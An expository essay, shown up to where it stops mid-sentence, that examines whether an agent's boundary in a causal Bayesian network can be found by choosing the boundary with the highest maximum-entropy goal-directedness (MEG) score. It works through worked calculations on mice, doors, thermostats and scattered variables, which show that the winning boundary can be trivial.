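# Choosing an agent's boundary by maximizing goal-directedness, and why the best-scoring boundary can be trivial

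## What does it mean to choose an agent's boundary by maximizing a score?

In philosophy and artificial intelligence research, an agent is a system that acts in pursuit of goals. Its boundary separates what belongs to it from what belongs to its environment. Researchers have proposed several measures of goal-directedness, which score how well a system's behaviour fits the hypothesis that it is pursuing some goal. Normally, someone first decides which parts of the world make up the agent, and the measure then scores those parts. But one could also try every possible boundary, score each, and keep the one with the highest score. The method would then find agents as well as score them. However, the highest score might go to something nobody would call an agent.

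### Systems that arrive without labels

Textbook models of agents specify the agent's boundary in advance. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a man called Alexei who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so the boundary between him and the game is clear. Emmy, the other character, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no well-defined input and output channels, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. An observer with a complete record of every particle in her world would find no label showing which ones belong to her.

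Modellers mostly just decide where an agent's boundary lies. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) complain that people often assume a causal model of an agent without much justification, and that a mistake at this stage can spoil a later safety analysis. They find a related gap in Flint's 2020 account of optimising systems, which are parts of the universe that move predictably towards a small set of target configurations. The account doesn't specify which part of such a system is the agent and which is its surroundings.

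To ask the question precisely, we need a description of the system that does not mention agents, such as a causal Bayesian network. The network consists of variables, arrows between them that never form a loop, and, for each variable, a table of probabilities given its direct causes (its parents). Multiplying the matching entry from each table gives the probability of a complete state of the system. Because the network is causal, we can also use it to predict the effect of an intervention, which forces a variable to take a value. To do this, we replace that variable's table with the fixed value and leave the other tables unchanged.

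The standard example has a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at one end. It can be modeled with three variables. S is the side the cheese is on, left or right with equal probability. D is the direction the mouse goes. T is whether the mouse gets the cheese. An arrow runs from S to D because the mouse can tell where the cheese is, and arrows run from both S and D to T.

In this network, D is a variable with a table, just like S. Turning the network into a model of an agent takes three more steps. First, the modeller makes D a *decision variable* by removing its table and asking what would happen under other tables. Any table that could fill the gap is called a *policy*. Second, the modeller names T as the *target variable*, which the supposed goal is about. Third, the modeller chooses a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome of T, such as +1 for cheese and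 −1 for no cheese. The utility function is a guess about the mouse, and nothing in the original network corresponds to it.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. The paper's measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), attempts to quantify how much ascribing goals helps with prediction.

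The calculation starts from every level of expected utility that some policy could achieve. For the mouse, these levels run from −1 (it always walks away from the cheese) to +1 (it always finds the cheese). If the calculation used only the highest level, only perfect agents would count as having goals.

At each level of expected utility, many policies may do equally well, and MEG keeps the most random (highest-entropy) one. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time on both sides has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. So does a mouse that always gets it right when the cheese is on the left but only 60% of the time when it is on the right. The first mouse's policy has higher entropy, so it represents "pursues cheese with competence 0.6". The second mouse's difference in accuracy between the two sides is an extra pattern that the goal does not explain. In a problem with a single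 decision, the policies MEG keeps all choose an action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility of the action), where β ranges from minus infinity (always worst) through zero (pure chance) to infinity (always best).

Next, find the setting of the dial that best predicts the actual behaviour. The yardstick is the average natural logarithm of the probability that the prediction gives to what the mouse really does. Last, subtract what a prediction of uniform chance would have achieved. As a formula:

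MEG = max over π′ of the average, under the actual policy π, of Σ [ ln π′(D | parents of D) − ln (1 / |dom D|) ]

Here π′ ranges over the policies that remain after the entropy step, the sum is over the decision variables, and |dom D| is the number of options D has.

For the mouse that goes the right way 80% of the time, the best setting is β = ln 2, which gives the correct direction a probability of 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Choosing uniformly at random gives ln ½ = −0.69, so the score, which is the difference, is 0.19 nats (a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms). A mouse that always finds the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its average log probability is 0 and its score is 0.69 nats.

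A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, arguing that such a consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than a consistent success, and they note that one could add a minus sign if one preferred. A mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, scores zero towards T even though its behaviour is perfectly predictable, because MEG counts only the predictability that a goal about T can explain. This zero is calculated from the definition and is not a published result. The mouse reaches the cheese half the time, so a policy that goes towards the cheese with probability p gives the mouse's moves an average log probability of ½ ln p + ½ ln (1 − p). This is largest at p = ½, where the policy predicts the moves no better than chance.

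MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is at least zero and at most the sum, over the decision variables, of the logarithm of the number of options. A uniformly random policy scores zero, and a policy reaches the maximum if it is the unique best or unique worst one for the utility function. One choice between two options can therefore contribute at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and ten such choices at most 6.93. They interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one, and say that a larger decision problem allows more of this evidence. This seems reasonable for a fixed decision problem but is more awkward when comparing problems of different sizes.

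MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores zero for any utility function it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that every policy is equally good at getting cheese in a maze without cheese, so a score of zero does not show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. The objection is right, but MacDermott and colleagues themselves say that a lack of evidence for a goal need not mean a lack of the goal.

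### When nobody knows the goal

Usually the observer has no particular utility function in mind, so MEG takes the maximum over a *utility class*, the set of functions the observer is prepared to consider. How rich that class should be is a separate question, but the most general version contains every function of the target variables. For the mouse this adds very little, because the scale and zero point of a utility function make no difference, so only three attitudes remain: wanting cheese, wanting no cheese, and not caring.

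In larger systems, taking the maximum is informative. MacDermott and colleagues tested it in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid in which an agent must get from one top corner to the other without falling off the cliff between them, while a wind sometimes pushes it upwards. As they increased the share of good moves replaced with random ones from 10% to 90%, the score with an unknown utility function fell from 26.1 to about 0.09. They also took optimal policies and widened the goal from one square to four. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 16.8 at three squares and was 18.9 at four, while the score with an unknown utility function stayed between 32 and 36. The policies headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the official one explained their behaviour better.

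In these results, the unknown-utility score with a single goal square (34.3) was lower than the score for the true reward (37.8). By definition, this shouldn't happen if the class contains the true reward, because the maximum over a class can't be lower than the value of one of its members. It probably happened because a neural network did the searching, and such a search guarantees only a lower bound. Any search over boundaries would rely on this search and inherit its errors.

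In all these runs, the candidate agent was the sequence of moves. The experiments never tested half of the moves, the wind alone, or the wind as part of the agent. The definition doesn't require comparing such alternatives. It assigns a number to a "hypothesised" set of decision variables, called **D** from here on, paired with a hypothesised set of target variables, **T**. According to the paper's limitations section, that number depends heavily on which variables one picks.

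### Does the boundary depend on who is looking?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, think this kind of dependence is unavoidable. They start from a definition, due largely to Barandiaran and colleagues, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its behaviour in light of them. They argue that each of these four parts requires a commitment that the system itself does not settle. They call the four commitments together a reference frame.

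Where an agent's boundary lies can depend on what the agent is doing. In an example from Niels Bohr, a person holding a stick may perceive the stick or use it to perceive other things. What counts as the source of an action depends on which causal variables the modeller includes. Goals are perhaps the worst case. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees fits the goal of doing so, a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill, and a utility function that is zero everywhere is compatible with any behaviour. Whether a system is adaptive depends on what one counts as a change. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change of rule does.

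MEG handles the zero utility function by scoring it zero, since that function predicts no better than chance. But this works only because MEG compares predictions with uniform chance, and choosing that baseline is a commitment of the sort that Abel and colleagues mean.

Their claim about boundaries relies on Jiang (2019), *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*. Programs that learn to play video games commonly shrink the screen image before they process it, and the shrinking can be counted as part of the program or as part of the game. The choice doesn't affect what happens, but it changes the optimal value function, which gives the reward to expect from each action in each situation. The situations are full images if the shrinking belongs to the program, and shrunken images if it belongs to the game. Jiang gives a toy problem with a single available action and two equally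 likely situations, worth 1 and 0, in which a learner predicts 0.5 throughout. A standard theorem guarantees an average reward of 0.5 with the boundary in one place but only −0.5 with it in the other, even though no reward in the problem is ever negative.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames, and a proof, to later work. They also concede that the boundary may differ in kind from the other three commitments, because choosing a boundary looks like choosing which system to talk about. The weakest step seems to me to be the one from "there are many plausible boundaries" to "the choice between them is arbitrary".

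Many lines pass near a scatter of data points, but the choice of line isn't arbitrary, because there is a rule for picking the best one.

### Letting the highest score decide

A possible reply is to choose the boundary that maximizes the score. Abel and colleagues partly suggest this when they mention predictive or explanatory power as a candidate criterion for choosing a frame, since MEG measures predictive power. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, proposed the same approach for a different measure. It is no objection to this rule that scores change with the boundary, because otherwise there would be nothing to maximize.

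Let **V** be the full list of variables in a causal Bayesian network, and let MEG(**D**; **T**) be the score of candidate agent **D** with target variables **T**, maximized over the utility class. The search has two versions.

- *Search over **D** alone.* Fix **T**. For every non-empty subset **D** of **V**, treat the members of **D** as decisions, read their actual policy off the network's own tables, and leave all other tables as they are. Return the **D** with the highest MEG(**D**; **T**).
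- *Joint search.* Let **T** vary as well, and return the pair (**D**, **T**) with the highest score.

Searching over **D** alone identifies who is steering a given outcome, while searching jointly over **D** and **T** also identifies which outcome is being steered. The joint search needs a rule about whether **D** and **T** may overlap because, as MacDermott and colleagues note, any deterministic policy has maximal goal-directedness towards its own actions, given a rich enough utility class. If **T** may contain D, the score for the mouse that always goes left rises from 0 to 0.69, because the mouse can be modelled as wanting to go left.

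Both searches are large. Twenty variables have 1,048,575 non-empty subsets, and about 3.5 billion pairs of non-empty **D** and **T** that do not overlap. People who look for Markov blankets, sets of variables that screen off the inside of a system from the outside, face the same difficulty. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) describes the number of possible blankets as growing combinatorially with the number of components. But the first question is whether the highest-scoring boundary would be worth finding even with unlimited computing power.

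No published work appears to have run this search with MEG, so the evidence has to come from small calculations on the definition. What they need to look for is a *degenerate optimum*, a winning boundary that is trivial or arbitrary. It could take three forms:

- *The whole world.* **D** swallows the mouse, the cheese and the corridor, and no environment remains for the agent to act on.
- *A tiny part.* **D** shrinks to a single switch or a single muscle, although the system contains a much more capable agent of which that part is a component.
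- *A scattered set.* **D** collects variables with no connection to one another, such as one of the mouse's turns, a valve in the next building and a traffic light.

Even a search that avoided all three would not make agency independent of a frame. Someone still has to choose the list **V**, how finely to record each variable, the utility class, and uniform chance as the baseline. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness indicates only the fit between a formal model and a system. Maximization doesn't refute them, but it can work even if they are right, as long as the fits of different boundaries are comparable, so that a higher score means a better boundary. This is a much weaker requirement than refuting them, though MEG may fail it too.

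### What would count as success

It helps to decide beforehand what counts as a good answer, because the test would otherwise be easy to rig in either direction. The system should be one whose builder knows where the agent is. Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia did this kind of test with different measures, taken from integrated information theory, checking whether they could delimit the agent in a minimal model of an agent interacting with an environment. For MEG, one might put a mouse in a simulated maze along with a clock and a door on a timer, shuffle the variables, and remove their names. The search would succeed if it returned roughly the set of variables that make up the mouse.

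It is fair to ask only that the search find roughly the right boundary, because people disagree about whether Bohr's stick is part of the person holding it, and real boundaries leak information. The LessWrong post *unsupervised agent discovery* emphasizes this leakage, since a perfectly sealed agent could not learn anything. A search can therefore leave it unclear whether the whiskers belong to the agent and still succeed, but it fails if it includes the clock.

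A boundary's size alone doesn't show that it is wrong. If a thermostat is the only goal-directed thing in a room, the method should pick the thermostat, and the test should include such a room along with the maze. It should also include two mice, a case that Rajcic and Søgaard use against single-agent models. MEG gives a candidate agent one utility function, so the score should ideally have two separate peaks when the mice compete for the cheese. When they cooperate, treating the pair as a single agent might be acceptable. The chosen boundary should also stay the same under harmless changes of description, such as recording a position in centimetres instead of metres.

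Finally, the test needs a system with no agent in it, such as Kenton and colleagues' example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. They do not count the rock as an agent because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. MEG does not test for this adaptation, because it depends only on what the system actually does. Suppose the model lists ten possible sizes for the rock, and only the actual size stops the water. The rock's "policy" is then uniquely optimal for stopping the water, so by the published bound it scores ln 10 = 2.30 nats, more than three times the perfect mouse's score.

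## Does the score rise as the candidate agent absorbs its surroundings?

Suppose we start with the mouse as the candidate agent and add its surroundings one variable at a time. Whether the score rises depends mainly on what the supposed goal can be about. If the goal can be about the candidate's own behaviour, the score never falls, so no candidate scores higher than the whole world. If the goal is about one fixed outcome outside the candidate, the score tends to rise when the added variable reliably helps bring about that outcome, and it can fall when the variable behaves randomly. The proofs and scores below are derived from MEG's definition and are not published results unless a source is named.

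### When the goal can be about the candidate's own behaviour

Let the target variables **T** include the candidate's own variables and their parents. For the mouse, this means that utility can depend on where the cheese is and which way the mouse goes. If every function of these variables is in the utility class, the score has a simple form:

MEG(**D**; **T**) = Σ [ ln |dom D| − H(D | parents of D) ]

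The sum is over the variables in **D**. H(D | parents of D) is the conditional entropy, which measures how unpredictable D remains once we know its parents. It is zero if the parents determine D, and ln |dom D| if D is uniformly random whatever its parents' values.

The score can't be higher than this, because no prediction of a random outcome has a better average log probability than the outcome's true distribution (Gibbs' inequality). The best prediction of D from its parents is therefore D's own table, with an average log probability of −H(D | parents of D). A uniform prediction gets −ln |dom D|, and the difference between the two averages is D's term in the sum.

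Next, we need a utility function that reaches this ceiling. MEG predicts with the most random policy at each level of expected utility, so the actual policy π has to be the most random one at its own level. The utility function that achieves this is the sum of the log probabilities of the actual choices:

U = Σ ln π(D | parents of D)

For the mouse that is right 80% of the time, U is ln 0.8 = −0.22 when it goes towards the cheese and ln 0.2 = −1.61 when it goes away. Let ρ be any other policy with the same expected utility as π. Then, writing E for an average under the policy in the subscript:

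H(ρ) = −E_ρ[Σ ln ρ] ≤ −E_ρ[Σ ln π] = −E_ρ[U] = −E_π[U] = H(π)

The inequality again follows from Gibbs' inequality, and the step from ρ to π holds because the two policies have the same expected utility. So ρ is no more random than π, and MEG can use π as the prediction.

This utility function fails when a probability is zero, because ln 0 is minus infinity. For a deterministic policy, we can instead award one point for each variable that takes the value its table specifies. The actual policy is then uniquely optimal, except for its choices in situations that never arise, and it reaches the published upper bound of Σ ln |dom D|. If the tables contain both zeros and intermediate probabilities, we can replace each zero with a tiny positive number and get as close to the formula as we like.

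The same trick is known from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that get a bonus for acting randomly as well as a reward for what they achieve. They prove that any policy that gives every action some probability is optimal for a reward built from the logarithms of its own probabilities, and for many other rewards that divide the payoff differently between now and later. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the result and describes the complete set of rewards that fit a policy. The difficulty in these papers is that behaviour doesn't reveal which reward an agent has, but a boundary search has a more basic problem, because any table of probabilities has a goal that fits it perfectly.

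In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. If any utility function is allowed, any variable counts as an agent, because a constant utility function makes every choice optimal. They add that a constant utility function makes no real predictions, and MEG already gives it a score of zero. The log-probability utility is harder to dismiss, because it predicts the behaviour as well as anything could.

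No term in the formula is negative, so adding a variable to the candidate never lowers the score. The upper bound from Gibbs' inequality also holds for any choice of targets. So if the search can choose both **D** and **T**, and the two can overlap, no pair scores higher than the whole world as the candidate and all of its variables as the targets.

In the mouse world, the cheese's position S is uniformly random and contributes 0. The mouse's move D contributes 0.193. The outcome T contributes ln 2 = 0.693, because S and D together determine whether the mouse gets the cheese. The whole world scores 0.89, compared with 0.19 for the mouse alone. More than three quarters of that 0.89 comes from the fact that a mouse that walks up to the cheese gets it, which reflects how the corridor works and isn't evidence of pursuing a goal. The set without S also scores 0.89, so the whole world ties for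 first place.

For the whole world, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of conceivable states minus the entropy of the actual state. The mouse world has eight conceivable states (ln 8 = 2.08) and an entropy of 1.19, so its score is again 0.89. The score here measures how orderly the world is. A world of a hundred lamps, all permanently off, would score 100 × ln 2 = 69.3 nats, well above the 37.8 that an optimal policy scored in the CliffWorld experiments.

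MacDermott and colleagues saw part of this problem. They warned about deterministic policies, and the formula extends their warning to random ones. They note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful. Suppose a model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) from a list of 50,000, and always continues a given prompt the same way. Over a thousand tokens it would score 1,000 × ln 50,000, or about 10,800 nats, whether the text was a careful plan or gibberish.

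Their remedy is to choose target variables that exclude the system's actions. This works only if the targets also exclude traces of those actions. For example, if the mouse that always goes left walks through snow and the target is the direction of its footprints, it scores 0.69, the same as when the target was the move itself.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that if intermediate variables carry all of the connection between a decision and a later outcome, the decision is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the outcome. In their example, an agent with a goal about next week must also appear to have a goal about tomorrow. They find this convenient because an observer doesn't have to look far into the future for evidence of a goal. But it also means a search that selects its own targets will tend to select ones close to the candidate's own actions.

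### When the goal is a fixed outcome outside the candidate

If we fix the target as T (whether the mouse gets the cheese) and exclude T from the candidate agent, the whole world no longer automatically gets the highest score.

Now suppose the cheese is behind a door that the mouse can't see. The mouse still goes the right way 80% of the time. It gets the cheese only if it goes the right way and the door is open. Cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth 0.

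Suppose first that the door is always open. The mouse alone scores 0.193, as before. To score the door alone, we keep the mouse's table fixed and find the best door policy. An open door gives an 80% chance of cheese and a shut door gives none, so leaving the door open is uniquely optimal. The door's goal-directedness score is therefore ln 2 = 0.693, more than three times the mouse's.

For the pair, let p be the probability that the mouse goes the right way and q the probability that the door is open. The expected utility is p × q. MEG asks for the most random combination at each value of this product. The mouse and the door each have two options and play the same role in the product, so at any level of utility above chance, the most random combination has p = q. (At very low levels it can be lopsided, but those policies predict worse than chance in the examples here.) The goal hypothesis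 therefore has to use a single success probability, r, for both. The average log probability of what actually happens is

0.8 ln r + 0.2 ln (1 − r) + ln r = 1.8 ln r + 0.2 ln (1 − r)

The first two terms come from the mouse and the last from the door. The expression is highest at r = 0.9, halfway between the mouse's 80% and the door's 100%, where it equals −0.650. Uniform chance gives 2 × ln ½ = −1.386, so the pair's score is −0.650 − (−1.386) = 0.736.

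The pair scores higher than either the mouse or the door alone. It scores lower than the sum of their separate scores, 0.886, because one level of competence has to describe both a fallible mouse and a perfect door.

If the door is instead open at random half the time, the mouse alone still scores 0.193. The door halves the value of going the right way, but the scale of a utility function makes no difference to MEG. For the pair, the average log probability becomes 1.3 ln r + 0.7 ln (1 − r), which is highest at r = 0.65. The score is 0.091, less than half of what the mouse gets alone. The same calculation gives the scores for other doors:

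| How often the door is open | Mouse alone | Door alone | Mouse and door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.193 | 0.693 | 0.736 |
| 80% of the time | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.385 |
| Half the time | 0.193 | 0 | 0.091 |
| 20% of the time | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0 |

When the door is as reliable as the mouse, the same level of competence fits both, and the pair's score is exactly the sum of their separate scores. When the door is open only 20% of the time, it counts as goal-directed by itself, because MEG scores keeping the cheese away as highly as providing it. But the door then usually blocks the cheese while the mouse usually heads for it, so no single goal of getting or avoiding the cheese predicts their combined behavior better than chance.

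In this example, the mouse and door together score higher than the mouse alone once the door is open more than about 63% of the time. So the search includes surroundings that reliably make the target more likely and leaves out noise.

Some additions don't change the score. If the candidate absorbs the cheese's position, which is uniformly random, the most random policy also leaves the position to chance, so the goal hypothesis predicts it exactly as well as the baseline does. Absorbing a clock on the wall, however regular it is, doesn't change the score either, because the cheese doesn't depend on the clock. Several sets therefore usually tie for the highest score, differing in which of these additions they include. One could break the ties by always choosing the smallest set, but that set would still include the door.

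It may sometimes be right to count the door as part of the agent. If the mouse's owner holds the door open because she is fond of the mouse, the door belongs to a larger system that feeds the mouse. But the door could also have rusted open years ago. Its table and score would be the same in both cases, because MEG depends only on what the variables do.

A condition from Jørgensen and colleagues would separate the two. They call a variable a non-trivial agent only if its behaviour would change under some change to how other parts of the system work. The owner might shut the door if the cheese were poisoned, but the rusted door would stay open. The whole world, treated as a single variable, also fails the condition because there is nothing outside it to respond to.

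The door matters because ordinary surroundings contain many things like it. The floor holds, the air is breathable, and the cheese stays where it is. We can write each of these as a two-valued variable that always takes the favourable value, and each then appears perfectly directed at the mouse's goal. Ten of them together score 10 × ln 2 = 6.93.

The search may even leave out the mouse. Suppose the mouse has to get through two doors that are always open. The doors score 2 × ln 2 = 1.386 without the mouse. With the mouse, the best common success probability is (0.8 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.933, and the score is 1.345. The search includes the mouse when there is only one open door, but when there are two, adding the mouse lowers the score because it is the least reliable part of the set. The search then picks the two open doors alone as the agent, which is a strange result.

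### When several agents have nothing to do with each other

Now suppose there are ten mice in ten separate corridors, each with its own cheese and no door, and each mouse gets its cheese 80% of the time. The target is all ten outcomes. If the utility function counts the cheeses obtained, the most random policy gives every mouse the same success probability, and 80% fits all of them. Together they score 10 × 0.193 = 1.93, ten times the score of one mouse. By Gibbs' inequality, no other utility function gives a higher score.

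MEG is an *additive score* in this example, meaning that its value for unconnected systems taken together is the sum of their separate values. The mice don't have to be alike. If some are more accurate, the utility function can give their cheeses more weight. If one mouse runs away from cheese, its cheese can have a negative weight. A single utility function could also add together one person's wish to win at chess and another's wish to grow tomatoes.

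This pooling requires a target that covers all the outcomes. If the target is only the first mouse's cheese, the other nine mice add nothing to the score. But a joint search also selects the target, so whenever it adds a mouse it can add that mouse's cheese too. Banning overlap between **D** and **T** doesn't prevent this, because the moves can all go into **D** and the outcomes into **T**. With two mice in separate corridors, a sensible score would peak at each mouse separately. Here the pair scores 0.385 and each mouse 0.193, so the search returns the pair.

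People sometimes treat a group as one agent, so pooling isn't always wrong. Jørgensen and colleagues contrast a well-organized team with "a random assortment of individuals pursuing independent courses of action". They propose calling a group a collective agent when a model that treats it as one agent successfully predicts its behaviour, including how it responds when something changes.

The researchers illustrate this with a simulation of five countries and 1,000 citizens, in which each country sets its pollution level by a vote. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels from a model in which each country was a single agent with its own utility function. They compared this model with a baseline that always predicted the levels from before the change.

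How well this worked depended on the voting system. When the median vote decided, the single-agent model's error was 88.6% lower than the baseline's. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which is designed to give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, it was 95.0% lower. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, the error was 9.3% higher than the baseline's. The authors say this last figure shows how hard it was to learn a suitable mapping from the citizens' preferences to the country's, so it doesn't prove that no such mapping exists. Still, the test can give evidence against treating a country as an agent. The ten mice could not fail in this way under MEG, because their joint score is the sum of ten positive numbers.

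### How finely the variables are divided

All these scores also depend on how the modeller describes each part. If the modeller records the position of the single always-open door using 1,000 values instead of two, and only one value lets the mouse through, leaving the door in that position is still uniquely optimal. But the door alone now scores ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats, up from 0.69, while the mouse's score stays at 0.193.

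MacDermott and colleagues mention that the choice between a two-valued variable and a fine-grained one may affect MEG. In a boundary search, this choice can change which set scores highest. When the door had two positions, the mouse and the door together scored higher than the door alone. With 1,000 positions, the door alone scores 6.9 and the pair only about 6.2. The door has 999 ways to fail and the mouse has one, so the most random policy at each level of utility assigns most of the failures to the door, which poorly describes a door that never fails. The mouse is no longer in the highest-scoring set, even though the door is just as open as before.

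Not every refinement has this effect. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 positions let the mouse through, and the door is always in one of those. The goal hypothesis doesn't distinguish between these 500 positions, so it can give each a probability of at most 1/500. The score is ln 1,000 − ln 500 = ln 2, the same as with two positions. In general, if a part always does what the target requires, its score is the negative logarithm of the fraction of its listed options that would have worked. Changing the units from metres to centimetres doesn't affect the score if this fraction stays the same. But a modeller can raise the door's score by listing more ways for it to be shut, and the definition doesn't fix how many to list.

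Dividing time more finely also raises the score. If the door has to stay open for a minute and the model records its state once a second, 60 variables replace one, and the score is 60 × ln 2 = 41.6 nats.

A more detailed target can also raise the score. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how to distinguish a goal from a more detailed version of it, such as wanting to win a tennis match and wanting to win it in under a certain number of minutes. When MEG takes the maximum over all utility functions, the more detailed target never scores lower, because every function of the coarser target is also a function of the more detailed one. For example, the score for the mouse that always goes left rises from 0 to 0.69 if the target also records which end of the corridor the mouse reaches.

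## Can the score peak at a thermostat or at a scattered set of variables?

The score can peak at either. A thermostat scores as high as a mouse that always finds the cheese, which is defensible. A scattered set of variables can also score highest, even if we exclude the whole world as a candidate, and that is much harder to defend. The scores below are calculations from MEG's definition, not published results.

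### A thermostat is a perfect mouse

Suppose a room starts at 19 or 21 degrees with equal probability. The room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on at 19 and off at 21, so the room always ends at 20.

This is the same decision problem as the mouse in the corridor. The starting temperature corresponds to the side the cheese is on, the heater's setting to the direction the mouse goes, and ending at 20 degrees to getting the cheese. All the probabilities match, so the scores do too. The thermostat scores ln 2 = 0.69 nats, like the perfect mouse. A mouse that goes the right way 99% of the time scores 0.64, and one that goes the right way 80% of the time scores 0.19. MEG therefore ranks the thermostat above every mouse except those that always find the cheese or always miss it, which score the same as the thermostat.

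This model leaves out the many things a mouse can do that a thermostat can't. Over a longer period, the thermostat outscores the mouse by a wider margin. Suppose the weather puts the room back at 19 or 21 at the start of every minute, and the target is the temperature at the end of every minute. The thermostat then makes 1,440 correct decisions a day and scores 1,440 × ln 2 = 998 nats.

Abel and colleagues use a thermostat to illustrate that we can draw a system's boundary in several ways, but in this case one of them has the highest MEG. Suppose the device has a sensor, a switch and a heater, and each passes a two-valued signal to the next. Each part scores ln 2 ≈ 0.69 by itself, because the room ends at 20 only if that part passes the signal on correctly. Together they score 3 × ln 2 ≈ 2.08. (A device whose sensor and switch both reversed the signal would work equally well, but when several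 policies tie, MEG uses the one that best predicts the behaviour.) With the room's final temperature as the target, the search therefore returns the whole device and not just its switch. It includes every part because every part is reliable, whereas in the example with two open doors it dropped the mouse because the mouse was fallible.

### Is a thermostat a wrong answer?

The idea that a thermostat has a goal is much older than MEG. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) ascribed to a simple thermostat three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal (that the room should be OK). The philosopher John Searle, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), called the claim about beliefs his all-time favourite exaggeration on behalf of computers.

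McCarthy distinguished between legitimate and useful ascriptions. Ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He thought ascribing beliefs to a thermostat was legitimate but unnecessary, since people understand thermostats well enough without doing so, and he admitted that he was partly trying to provoke.

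McCarthy found it useful to ascribe beliefs to the thermostats in his own house. When the upstairs was too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold, or whether the furnace's thermostat was mistaken about the water. Neither was mistaken, and the cause was a stuck valve. McCarthy would even say that a thermostat with cut wires still knows whether the room is too cold, since that description helps whoever has to fix it. MEG gives that thermostat a score of zero because the measure detects steering, successful or not, and the thermostat can no longer affect the temperature.

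McCarthy also preferred to ascribe as few beliefs as possible, so a stone that never does anything gets none. MEG has no equivalent rule, which is why the rock in the pipe and the door that had rusted open scored well.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, calls the thermostat "as degenerate a case of intentional system as could conceivably hold our attention". An intentional system, in his sense, is one whose behaviour we can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He asks whether a lectern would also qualify. If we suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett excludes it because we already knew that it would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. MEG can't exclude the lectern this way, because it compares the goal hypothesis with uniform chance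 instead of with what we already knew.

Dennett argues that whether something has beliefs doesn't depend on how clever the observer is. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. If they don't see that many other movements would have placed the same order, he argues, they are missing a real pattern. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* makes a similar point with an animal that seeks food in many ways. No single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours, so the goal unifies them. A simple thermostat has only one way of reaching its goal, and one mechanism explains all its behaviour, so an engineer doesn't need to think of it as wanting anything.

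For Dennett, a thermostat differs from a person in how richly it is connected to the world. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say that its states are about temperature. He imagines giving the thermostat eyes to see people shivering, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy its own fuel. As he adds connections, another job for the same device becomes harder to find.

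MEG partly captures the improved thermostat's versatility. Choosing the cheapest of eight fuel dealers can add up to ln 8 ≈ 2.08 nats to its score, but so can three minutes of ordinary switching. Because repetition can raise the score as much as versatility does, we can't conclude from a high total that a system is the kind of agent Dennett finds interesting.

If the question is what keeps this room at 20 degrees, the thermostat is the right answer, and a method that couldn't return it would be worse. That answer doesn't help us find the most capable agent in the house, but MEG isn't defined as a measure of capability across different tasks.

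López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, argue that ordinary feedback control is not enough for agency, because someone else specifies what a thermostat senses, what it controls and what counts as success. They consider returning to a preferred state too permissive a test, since flames and hurricanes also show stable or recurrent behaviour. On their account, a system is autonomous if it regenerates the constraints that keep it going, as a cell rebuilds its own membrane. An autonomous system is goal-directed if it tends to maintain the conditions it needs to survive, and it is an agent if it also adjusts how it interacts with its environment in anticipation of what might happen.

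The mouse passes this test and the thermostat doesn't. A synthetic system could also pass if it had the same kind of organization. But the test needs information that our three-variable network doesn't contain. A thermostat that rebuilt its own worn parts could have the same table of responses as an ordinary one, and MEG would then give both the same score. López-Díaz and Gershenson's reason for excluding thermostats therefore can't be derived from how well a goal predicts the switching.

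### Nearer targets never lose

So far the target has been fixed. MacDermott and colleagues' theorem about intermediate variables matters when the search also selects the target. They call the goals it describes *pseudo-terminal*, because a means to an end looks like something the agent wants for its own sake.

In symbols, if a set of intermediate variables **M** screens off **D** from a later target **T**, so that once we know **M**, learning **D** tells us nothing more about **T**, then:

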